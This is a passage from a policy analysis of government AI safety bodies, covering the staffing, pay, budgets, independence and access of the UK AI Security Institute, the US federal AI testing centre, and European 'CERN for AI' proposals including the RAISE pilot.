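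The AI Security Institute also measured how long dangerous abilities remain under a company's control. A company can monitor and restrict the use of a closed model, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The institute tested both kinds on cybersecurity tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a new closed model is good at hacking, defenders may therefore have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

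The institute also pays for research by people it doesn't employ. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* covered the start of its main grant scheme, the Alignment Project, which has since grown to £30 million. The scheme offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. The alignment team ran it, so some of the people who knew the scheme best were among those who left for Resolution.

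Some of the institute's testing has led companies to fix problems. In 2025 it tested whether people could misuse OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for biological harm and found dozens of weaknesses in the models' safeguards. It passed such findings to the developers so that they could make changes. Secrecy hides much of this benefit from outsiders, as it does with the nuclear tests at the US laboratories.

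### Access without a legal right

No law requires a company to let UK AISI test its models. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

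The arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who argue that it can no longer take that access for granted. Even a British law requiring access might not have removed the threat, because American companies would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments, and most would probably have complied with their own.

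Beaumont responds to doubts about voluntary access by saying that developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and realistic. This is plausible, since a company would rather have a government tester find a weakness than have a criminal find it. The UK also has agreements that commit Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. But a company has less reason to cooperate when it expects a damaging result, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

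If the institute lost access to closed models, it could still test open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. On cybersecurity, open-weight models can do roughly what closed models could do four to seven months earlier. Testing them would be a poor substitute for testing a new closed model before its release, but it would still let the government follow the general trend.

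Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. They want it to help private British firms become trusted testers and to study how to verify what AI developers and agents have done. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use the institute's open testing software, Inspect. This work would continue despite another dispute over access, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff.

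### Researchers who used to work for the companies

An institute that hires from the companies it tests may see AI as those companies do. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a company, where researchers had larger models and deeper access to them. He now calls that a "bad take" and blames it partly on the outlook he had acquired in industry. He still thinks some research, such as large-scale training experiments, is easiest at a company.

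Money creates a different risk, because a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to judge Claude leniently. The public evidence doesn't suggest that this has happened. The institute publicised bad behaviour by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in August 2026, and the senior researchers who left chose non-profit or public roles.

The closest case to a conflict of interest involves Matt Clifford, an adviser who helped to organise the Bletchley summit. In September 2026 he resigned as chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, because of a role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that the chair of a parliamentary select committee said questions remained. Clifford was not on the institute's staff, but the case shows that a small circle of people shapes British AI policy.

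The government has rules on the jobs that officials can take after they leave. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of how these rules apply to senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, and recommended ways to modernise them. Stricter rules would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient tester with a job. They could also deter good candidates, who might not accept £90,000 a year if the job closed off better-paid work afterwards.

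### The change of name

Ministers can redirect the institute at will. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" in the government's approach to responsible AI and linked them to economic growth, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS Group, the defence and aerospace industry's trade body.

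Critics objected to the closer ties with defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It warned that frontier models have security flaws that make them dangerous in military use. A government that wants to use these models for defence may not welcome tests that show they are unsafe for that purpose.

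Beaumont describes the new remit as clearer and more focused. The change was also smaller than the new name implies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper of 2023, already included both safety and security in the institute's scope. Research on alignment and on people losing control of AI continued after February 2025, and the Alignment Project began later that year, so fears that the institute would drop these subjects have been wrong so far. A researcher who wanted to study bias had more reason to complain, but could not appeal to academic freedom.

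Ministers have less need to interfere while the institute is doing well. Irving found that friction with the rest of government decreased during his time there because good results earned the staff more freedom. However, outsiders cannot see much of the ministers' influence. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and it omits the details of its research on chemical and biological risks. Outsiders can assess the studies it releases, but they cannot know whether it has withheld a result to protect the public or to spare a minister or a company embarrassment.

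## The US federal testing centre and the proposal for a national AI laboratory

UK AISI's American counterpart does similar work with far fewer people. President Biden's administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and its staff have always been federal employees.

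The centre had only 20 to 30 full-time staff in March (Mahmood, 2026), while UK AISI has more than 100 staff in technical roles alone. The figure for the centre comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded.

### Pay and terms

In December 2025 the centre advertised for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The 1% federal pay rise of January 2026 takes that range to about $122,000 to $197,000. The upper figure is the maximum on ordinary federal pay scales and two-thirds of the base salary in OpenAI's early-career notice. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal maximum in total pay, and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s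 AI Agenda*.

UK AISI's top salary is worth about the same as the American centre's, and its lowest technical salary is only £65,000, or about $88,000. American researchers have better-paid alternatives, so the same salary is less competitive in San Francisco, where the American centre has one of its two offices. Even so, the British government has hired a hundred technical staff at these rates, so the federal pay cap can't be the only reason the American centre is so small.

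The cap also has some give in it. Mahmood points out that agencies can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. In 2025, a researcher at the top of the scale could therefore have received

$195,200 × 1.25 = $244,000

without special approval. That is close to the top of the range for Livermore's senior machine learning post. Of course, the centre needs the money to pay such bonuses, and it has very little.

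NIST now recruits for the centre under direct-hire authority, which the government grants for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Officials can choose any qualified applicant without ranking all of them or giving veterans preference. This makes hiring simpler and faster but does not raise salaries.

According to a notice on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, recruits to the team that assesses frontier models must pass a drug test and may have to serve a one-year trial. The job ends after the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The appointment can last up to four years without a new competition. A researcher who left a permanent company job would therefore lose some job security as well as taking a pay cut.

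The centre employs only US citizens, whereas UK AISI hires people of almost any nationality for technical work. At the end of September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

### The budget

Published accounts put the centre's annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress allotted it "up to $10,000,000", in the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts half of the loan:

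$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

The regular budget is therefore $10 million, and the rest was temporary. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times as much.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Its analysts took the centre's tasks from the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement and worked out how many staff each would need. They consulted leading evaluation organisations and compared staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. They put the cost of each employee at about $351,000, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs.

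| Part of the estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing frontier expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about $32 million |

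The analysts added 10% to staff costs for overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. These rules make it possible to work out roughly how many people the estimate assumes:

$84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ≈ $64.7 million for staff

$64.7 million ÷ $351,000 ≈ 184 people.

That is at least six times the staff the centre had in March. Computing would get less than $6 million.

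The total depends heavily on how many people the analysts think each task needs. They are also inconsistent about whether the total is a minimum, writing "at least" in the summary and "up to" in the appendix. Their cheaper $26 million version would cover basic evaluations and standards. The larger weakness is that they price every post at the top of the ordinary federal scale, while accepting that senior researchers will cost more. An extra $74 million would create the posts, but the estimate can't show that enough good researchers would take them.

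The administration wants to cut funding for the laboratory programmes of NIST, the centre's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million in 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). But it would increase AI funding by $17 million. The request would give the centre $27 million, almost exactly the cost of the Institute for Progress's cheaper version.

### Directors and shareholdings

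Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House forced him out after realising that he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months; Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then.

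UK AISI built its reputation by hiring research leaders from OpenAI and DeepMind. If someone can lose the top job in Washington because they worked at a frontier company, other researchers at such companies have reason to hesitate before applying, whatever the salary.

Company shares are another obstacle. Federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester who owns Anthropic shares can't test Claude. Share options can cause the same problem. Mahmood notes that recruits from industry therefore have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. They also have to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after.

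The rule that researchers must sell their company shares to join the centre costs them most when the company is growing fast. Suppose a researcher sells $1 million of shares and the price doubles during her two years at the centre. Unless she has reinvested the money equally well, she has missed out on $1 million, more than five years' salary at the top of the pay scale. But the government should keep the rule for people who test models, because nobody should have to trust a safety test run by someone who profits if the model passes.

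### What the centre tests and publishes

The centre's best-known public work concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and in May 2026 it published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

American companies voluntarily give the centre access to their models. OpenAI and xAI are among those with agreements, and the centre expanded its agreements with industry in May. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply versions with fewer or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified settings.

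In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, under the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that its findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

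The centre had still not resumed publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It still issues guidance, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some hacking results secret, but they are weaker for DeepSeek's models, since anyone can download and test them and UK AISI has published results for one of the same models.

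In October the White House also planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Because the model reviews are secret, outsiders couldn't tell if that happened.

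### A laboratory outside the civil service

Four proposals would bring in more experts without relying on ordinary federal jobs.

| Proposal | Scale | Pay | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI laboratory | Dozens of researchers at first, possibly hundreds of staff later | Outside federal scales | A contractor |
| Special hiring authority | Up to 20 experts | Extra payments above the usual range | The agency |
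| Part-time reserve | Up to 130 days a year for each person | Private salary, plus government pay for days worked | Usual employer and the agency |
| Emergency corps | Experts called up in a crisis | Compensation similar to that of military reservists | Usual employer, then the agency |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre, the legal form of most Energy Department laboratories. A contractor would therefore employ the laboratory's staff.

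Researchers at the proposed laboratory would develop tests that predict how models behave in real use, which the government could use as a basis for standards. They would look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone can trigger) and ways round a model's safeguards, and advise on which models or chips need export controls. Some would do longer-term research on interpretability and keeping AI systems under control. The laboratory would mostly study models that others had trained, so its computing would cost millions of dollars a year, far less than training frontier models.

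The Federation suggests two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That comparison makes the laboratory look too cheap:

$130 million ÷ 700 ≈ $186,000 per employee, including overheads.

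The Institute for Progress allows $351,000 for each employee on a federal salary. At that rate, 700 people would cost about $246 million before computing costs, and the proposed laboratory is supposed to pay more than the government. It would have to be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute or have a much bigger budget.

Legal freedom to pay more doesn't guarantee higher pay. Argonne has that freedom, but its AI post pays at most about $147,000, which is $48,000 below the maximum in the centre's December notice. The Federation's proposal relies partly on attracting researchers with the chance to choose important problems and publish the results. It notes that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts despite drastically lower salaries.

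A contractor's staff would be harder for the White House to reassign than civil servants. But they would still depend on the Commerce Department for funding, and the department could interfere through the contract. The Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and this led to complaints of micromanagement. Commerce would need to include a right to publish in the contract from the start, with narrow exceptions for dangerous results.

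Before setting up a new laboratory, Commerce must show under federal rules that no existing source can meet its needs. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves the military, that NIST's existing contractor-run centre specialises in cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Berkeley mainly use AI for science. This is broadly right, but the Energy Department's experts have already tested Claude for nuclear knowledge, and an existing laboratory could add a team sooner. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which the Federation admits is a long time in AI.

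### Exceptions and part-time experts

Mahmood would keep the experts inside government but let an agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" without the normal procedures and pay them more than colleagues in comparable jobs. The Pentagon already has a similar power for other specialists. The proposal is the most direct answer to low pay, but it does little for independence, because officials could still tell these experts what to test and forbid them to publish.

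Twenty recruits on higher pay could nearly double the staff of an organisation of 20 to 30, and UK AISI's early hiring suggests that a few respected researchers make it easier to recruit others. Colleagues on ordinary pay may resent them, but the centre already competes with companies that pay its staff's peers several times as much.

Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technical experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. He suggests that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and security clearances for a pilot. Federal salaries would matter much less to people who still had a company income for the rest of the year.

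Independence is the main problem with this plan. An engineer who spends half her working year at OpenAI shouldn't test OpenAI's models for the government, and she also has an interest in how its rivals' models score. Mahmood has a reasonable answer, since he wants reservists mainly to help the Pentagon adopt AI, which involves plenty of work besides safety testing. For testing, the government could fill the reserve with professors and non-profit researchers who own no shares in the companies concerned.

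### Experts on call

The Institute for Law & AI addresses the narrower problem of bringing in outside experts within days if, for instance, someone steals a frontier model or an AI agent spreads across computer networks. Even the fast hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top secret clearance can take more than a year.

Each existing route into government also has a limitation. One lets the government share salary costs with a university or non-profit, but excludes people from for-profit companies. Another admits company staff as consultants, but bars them from doing work that regular employees already do. A third allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost.

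The institute's main remedy is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up in a crisis, with job protection like that of military reservists. The government could also keep contractors on retainer. The cost argument for a corps is strong because employing hundreds of specialists year-round at competitive salaries would be very expensive, whereas corps members would keep their usual pay until the government called them up.

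In an emergency, however, the people who know a model best probably work for the company that built it. That company will need them itself and may refuse to release them, and they may be reluctant to blame their employer. The institute recognises the first problem and would also recruit from universities, non-profits and contractor-run laboratories. Company engineers could explain how their model works while these outsiders investigated what went wrong. That division of labour seems workable, but only if the outsiders have already studied frontier models, which is a job for permanent staff.

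### What Washington has done

In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which places 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, so many technical workers will at least consider a government salary. It is unclear how many of them could evaluate a frontier model.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed a bill to establish the centre in law. Young's office said the bill matched the administration's priorities (Office of Senator Young, 2026). A House bill followed on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

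The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the Institute for Progress's cheaper version would cost. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan includes $100 million for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reports. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million.

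The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains a version of the special hiring authority. It would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay each as much as the vice-president's official salary, about $290,000. That is just under the base salary in OpenAI's early-career notice. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew it too.

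The text would let the secretary study whether to turn the centre into a separate agency within the department, but it doesn't provide for a national AI laboratory. It also wouldn't give researchers a right to publish. The director could release an evaluation or keep it secret, and would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had supplied.

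## Proposals for a CERN for AI, and what Europe has funded

Several proposals for a public AI laboratory in Europe take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve governments founded by treaty in 1954. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues write in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that one of the founders' aims was to stop European scientists leaving for the United States. European politicians now have much the same worry about AI researchers.

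### CERN as an employer

The treaty makes CERN an international organisation, so no single government controls it. Its member states, of which there were 25 in mid-2025, contribute roughly in proportion to national income and provide most of its budget of about CHF 1.3 billion a year. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, members commit for at least seven years before they may withdraw. By contrast, the US laboratories depend on what Congress decides each year.

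CERN employs few of the physicists who work on its experiments. About 12,000 scientists use its machines, but it has only about 2,700 staff and several hundred fellows on fixed terms. Most of the staff are engineers, technicians and administrators, and only a few per cent are research physicists. A typical user is a professor or doctoral student paid by a university. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write in *CERN for AI* that CERN "employs" some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, but this can only be true of its users.

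New staff at CERN usually start on a five-year contract and can later compete for a permanent one. They generally pay no national income tax on their salaries, and they take employment disputes to an international tribunal in Geneva because national labour law doesn't apply. Recent fellowships for young researchers have paid roughly CHF 6,500 a month after tax. That is a little under $100,000 a year at late-2025 exchange rates, or a third of the base salary in OpenAI's early-career notice, although OpenAI's figure is before tax.

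As an employer, CERN is more like a supercomputing centre than a frontier AI company. It maintains a machine that nobody else has, and universities pay most of the people who use it. Its treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

### Three ideas with one name

People use "CERN for AI" for at least three different institutions.

One proposal is for a single large laboratory with its own staff and computers. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called for an international AI effort modelled on CERN in a New York Times article in July 2017. The most detailed European version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It published a report by Juijn and colleagues on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, and a blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues in early 2025.

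Another proposal is a network of existing laboratories. Two groups of European researchers began organising such networks in 2018. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning, while CLAIRE covers AI more broadly. CLAIRE also wanted a central facility where researchers from different countries could meet and work, so its plan lies between a network and a single laboratory.

The most radical proposals would give one international body the sole right to build the most advanced AI systems. Ian Hogarth, later UK AISI's first chair, described such a body in the Financial Times in April 2023. He imagined a secure "island" for the most dangerous research, with a ban on building such systems anywhere else. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would enforce a worldwide moratorium on other advanced AI development. CERN has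 never had such a monopoly, since other countries are free to build colliders, and China is considering one.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, brought the name "CERN for AI" into official policy in July 2024. While seeking a second term, she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. She didn't say whether it would be a laboratory or a network.

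### What €31.5 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues estimated that a single European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion. Other proposals they reviewed ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. The later blueprint keeps the estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
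| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion | 41% |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion | 21% |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion | 16% |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion | 14% |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| Other operations | €1 billion | 3% |

The energy figure looks too high. The stated assumptions (470 megawatts of computing equipment at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour) give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. Dividing the budget by the number of staff gives

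€31.5 billion ÷ 3,000 people ÷ 3 years = €3.5 million per person per year,

of which €500,000 is the cost of employing her. Most of the rest pays for computing. Each GB200 contains two AI chips, so there would be about 133 chips for every member of staff, including administrators. A typical academic group has four older ones.

The staff would work mainly at one "talent hub", in a city with good transport links and an established AI community. The computers could be elsewhere, at one to five sites with plentiful clean power. Juijn and colleagues oppose spreading the chips across every member state, because chips on the same training run have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down.

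They wrote in 2024 that one site with 40,000 superchips could match the models that leading companies were then developing. Their estimate has dated quickly. At 40% of theoretical speed, one site would perform

80,000 chips × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

One site could train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in less than six days. If a frontier training run now takes about fifty times as much computing, it would occupy that site for nine months, or all five sites for just under two months if the connections between them were good enough. The laboratory could therefore train large models only by giving one project most of its computing power for weeks, but it is supposed to pursue several ambitious projects at once.

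Raising the money would also be difficult. The laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, more than three-quarters of the average annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The Centre's researchers suggest combining contributions from the EU, national governments and companies, and possibly joint borrowing by EU states. The laboratory could also earn some money by licensing its models and renting out spare chips.

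### How the laboratory would hire and pay

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU uses for research partnerships with companies. They chose it after commissioning a comparison of six existing models, including CERN's. Negotiating a new treaty would take years, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

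Their other argument for a Joint Undertaking is that it can offer competitive salaries and hire people of any nationality. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, is not an encouraging example, because its founding regulation puts its staff under the EU's ordinary employment rules. It recruited 21 people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36, but missed its target. It blamed this on having few administrators and on the difficulty of finding specialised experts. To offer competitive salaries, the new laboratory would need a founding law with different pay rules, and EU governments would have to agree to pay its researchers far more than their own officials.

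The €500,000 allowance is generous for a public institution. It is worth about $580,000, compared with the $351,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for each employee of the US testing centre. The allowance covers more than salary, however. If benefits and other costs add 80% to salary, as the Institute for Progress assumes, the average salary would be

€500,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ €278,000, or about $322,000.

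That is slightly more than OpenAI's early-career base. As an average for the whole staff, it would allow the laboratory to pay good researchers close to a company salary if support staff earned less, but it wouldn't match the equity. The laboratory would also need 3,000 people, which is more than CERN's staff and about thirty times UK AISI's technical staff. Juijn and colleagues describe the supply of AI talent as "painfully limited", so recruiting that many people may be harder than funding their salaries.

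They propose hiring a few famous scientists first, as UK AISI did with Geoffrey Irving and its American counterpart did with Paul Christiano, both former OpenAI researchers. They expect the head of infrastructure would have to come from a large technology company, because few people elsewhere know how to build computing clusters of this size.

The laboratory would employ only some of the researchers on its projects. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow part of their design from ARPA, the US defence research agency. Programme directors would have three months to develop a plan and defend it before independent experts. They could then spend five to seven years pursuing it, with broad freedom to award grants and form partnerships. On open projects they would mostly fund researchers at universities and companies, who would stay with their employers. The laboratory would hire its own teams for sensitive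 work and for building large models, which take long, close collaboration.

### Safety research and security

At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending would go to what the blueprint calls foundational programmes, which include interpretability, more reliable reasoning, and AI systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. A quarter of the whole budget would be about €2.6 billion a year, more than thirty times UK AISI's funding, and a quarter of the staff would be 750 people.

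Some of that work would be only loosely about safety. Getting a model to make fewer false statements, for example, also makes it a better product, so companies already have good reason to pay for it. But the quarter is a minimum. Petropoulos and colleagues set it because they expect money to shift towards quick, practical results otherwise, which is a sensible precaution in an institution that also has to help European industry.

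Most of the laboratory's research would be open to outside partners. Work on dangerous capabilities, and on models above set risk thresholds, would have much stronger security. Juijn and colleagues use a security scale from the RAND research organisation, on which level 1 stops amateurs and level 5 might stop the most capable governments. They propose levels 1 and 2 for open work and levels 3 and 4 for restricted work. Staff doing restricted work could face occasional integrity tests and monitoring for insider threats.

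These rules would make the secure part unlike CERN, where physicists from rival countries work together and publish everything. A researcher in the secure part could study dangerous models closely but might not be able to discuss the results with former colleagues. To limit secrecy, the blueprint calls for whistleblower protection, published safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, including those still in training. Managers could close a programme that hid information without a clear security reason.

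National political representatives would make the main strategic decisions, with votes partly weighted by each country's contribution. They could appoint and dismiss the executive director but would have no say in daily operations. One independent board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models.

The laboratory would start by making its models open. It would license riskier ones to selected companies, and if a model were too dangerous even for that, it would run the model itself and sell access. Petropoulos and colleagues note that selling access could bring in more than the research costs. It would also give the laboratory a commercial interest in its most dangerous models. Its safety researchers would then be in a similar position to those at OpenAI or Anthropic, except that their employer would answer to governments.

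### RAISE

The European Commission chose a network, launching the pilot of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) as a "virtual institute" at a conference in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, said there would be no new physical institute and that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists, according to Science|Business (2025).

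*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (European Commission, 2025) sets out two aims for RAISE. The first, "Science for AI", is research on AI itself, including how to make it safe and reliable. The second, "AI in science", is to help biologists, physicists and others use AI, and most of the pilot's money is for this.

The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reports that €75 million of this is for AI talent. Science|Business gives budgets for three of the pilot's four parts, and comparing them with these totals suggests the fourth's budget.

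| Part of the pilot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Networks of research groups in fields such as materials science and agriculture | €28 million |
| Doctoral networks | €30 million |
| Laboratory automation | €32 million |
| "Science for AI" | probably about €17 million |

The first two parts and the last total €75 million, which matches the figure for talent. Adding laboratory automation brings the total to €107 million. If this is right, about a sixth of the pilot's funding goes to research on AI itself. Science|Business also mentions a €30 million call to develop foundation models for science, which must have come from another budget.

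The blueprint's laboratory would cost nearly 300 times as much as the pilot. The gap narrows to about 45 times if one counts the €600 million that the Commission may spend on access to AI gigafactories, the very large computing sites it plans to set up with governments and companies. At the laboratory's estimated building costs, €600 million would pay for about 4,900 superchips:

€24.5 billion ÷ 200,000 = €122,500 for each superchip, with its building and connections

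€600 million ÷ €122,500 ≈ 4,900.

This is only a guide to scale, since the Commission is paying for access and start-ups will share it. Even so, 4,900 superchips would be a great improvement for European academics. Researchers on some EU projects already have priority on EuroHPC's machines.

### Who employs a RAISE researcher

RAISE employs no researchers. Those it funds work for the universities and institutes that win its grants, usually at those institutions' normal rates of pay. The arrangement resembles CERN's relationship with its users, but RAISE lacks CERN's machine and permanent staff.

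The doctoral networks come closest to creating new posts. Digital AI Finance's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science* gives a living allowance of €4,250 a month, with another €710 for mobility and €660 for people with families. The host institution also gets €2,800 a month for training and other costs. EU allowances of this kind have to cover the employer's social contributions, so a student takes home considerably less. With every allowance included, three years would cost

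€8,420 × 36 months ≈ €303,000,

and €30 million would support about 100 doctoral students. They will use AI in many different disciplines, so only some are likely to become AI researchers in the sense that OpenAI or UK AISI would recognise.

The "Science for AI" call is more relevant to those employers. According to CORDIS's *Apply AI*, the Commission wanted a group of leading AI research institutes, each with its own legal status, dedicated facilities and a significant number of research teams. AI branches of broader research institutions could also take part. The winners must agree on a five-year research agenda with targets and milestones, and work together as a distributed "European AI Institute". They will jointly supervise doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In the first year, they must also invite other laboratories and individual experts to collaborate.

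Participants have to notify the EU before they transfer ownership of results or license them exclusively, and the EU can object for up to four years after the project ends. This gives the public some protection if a company wants sole rights to an invention, but it doesn't prevent the company from hiring the inventor.

At the blueprint's average cost of €500,000 per person, €17 million would employ about 34 people for a year. On ordinary academic contracts, it would employ several times as many. But the institutes sharing the money may see only a small increase in staff if they already have many research teams.

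### The pilot in late 2026

A year after its launch, RAISE had set up some of its organisation but had produced little research. The SCIANCE project, which is testing a secretariat for RAISE, held its first meeting on 13 January 2026. The project covers five areas, from fundamental physics to the humanities (OpenAIRE, *SCIANCE project kicks off*, 2026). In June the Commission was still seeking members for RAISE's academic advisory board, with applications open until 4 September (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

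HaDEA (2025), the EU agency that handles some of the grants, lists 21 April 2026 as the deadline for the networks in particular scientific fields. The "Science for AI" call has also closed, according to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*. The deadline for the doctoral networks was not until 24 November, so their students will start in 2027 at the earliest, three years after von der Leyen's promise.

RAISE made its most visible progress on 15 October 2026, when it opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and collaborators (EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026)). At about the same time, the Commission began collecting pledges from industry and charities. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Donors can contribute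 computing power, access to models, software or training, and must promise sustained support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. These gifts raise the same concerns about independence as gifts to the NAIRR.

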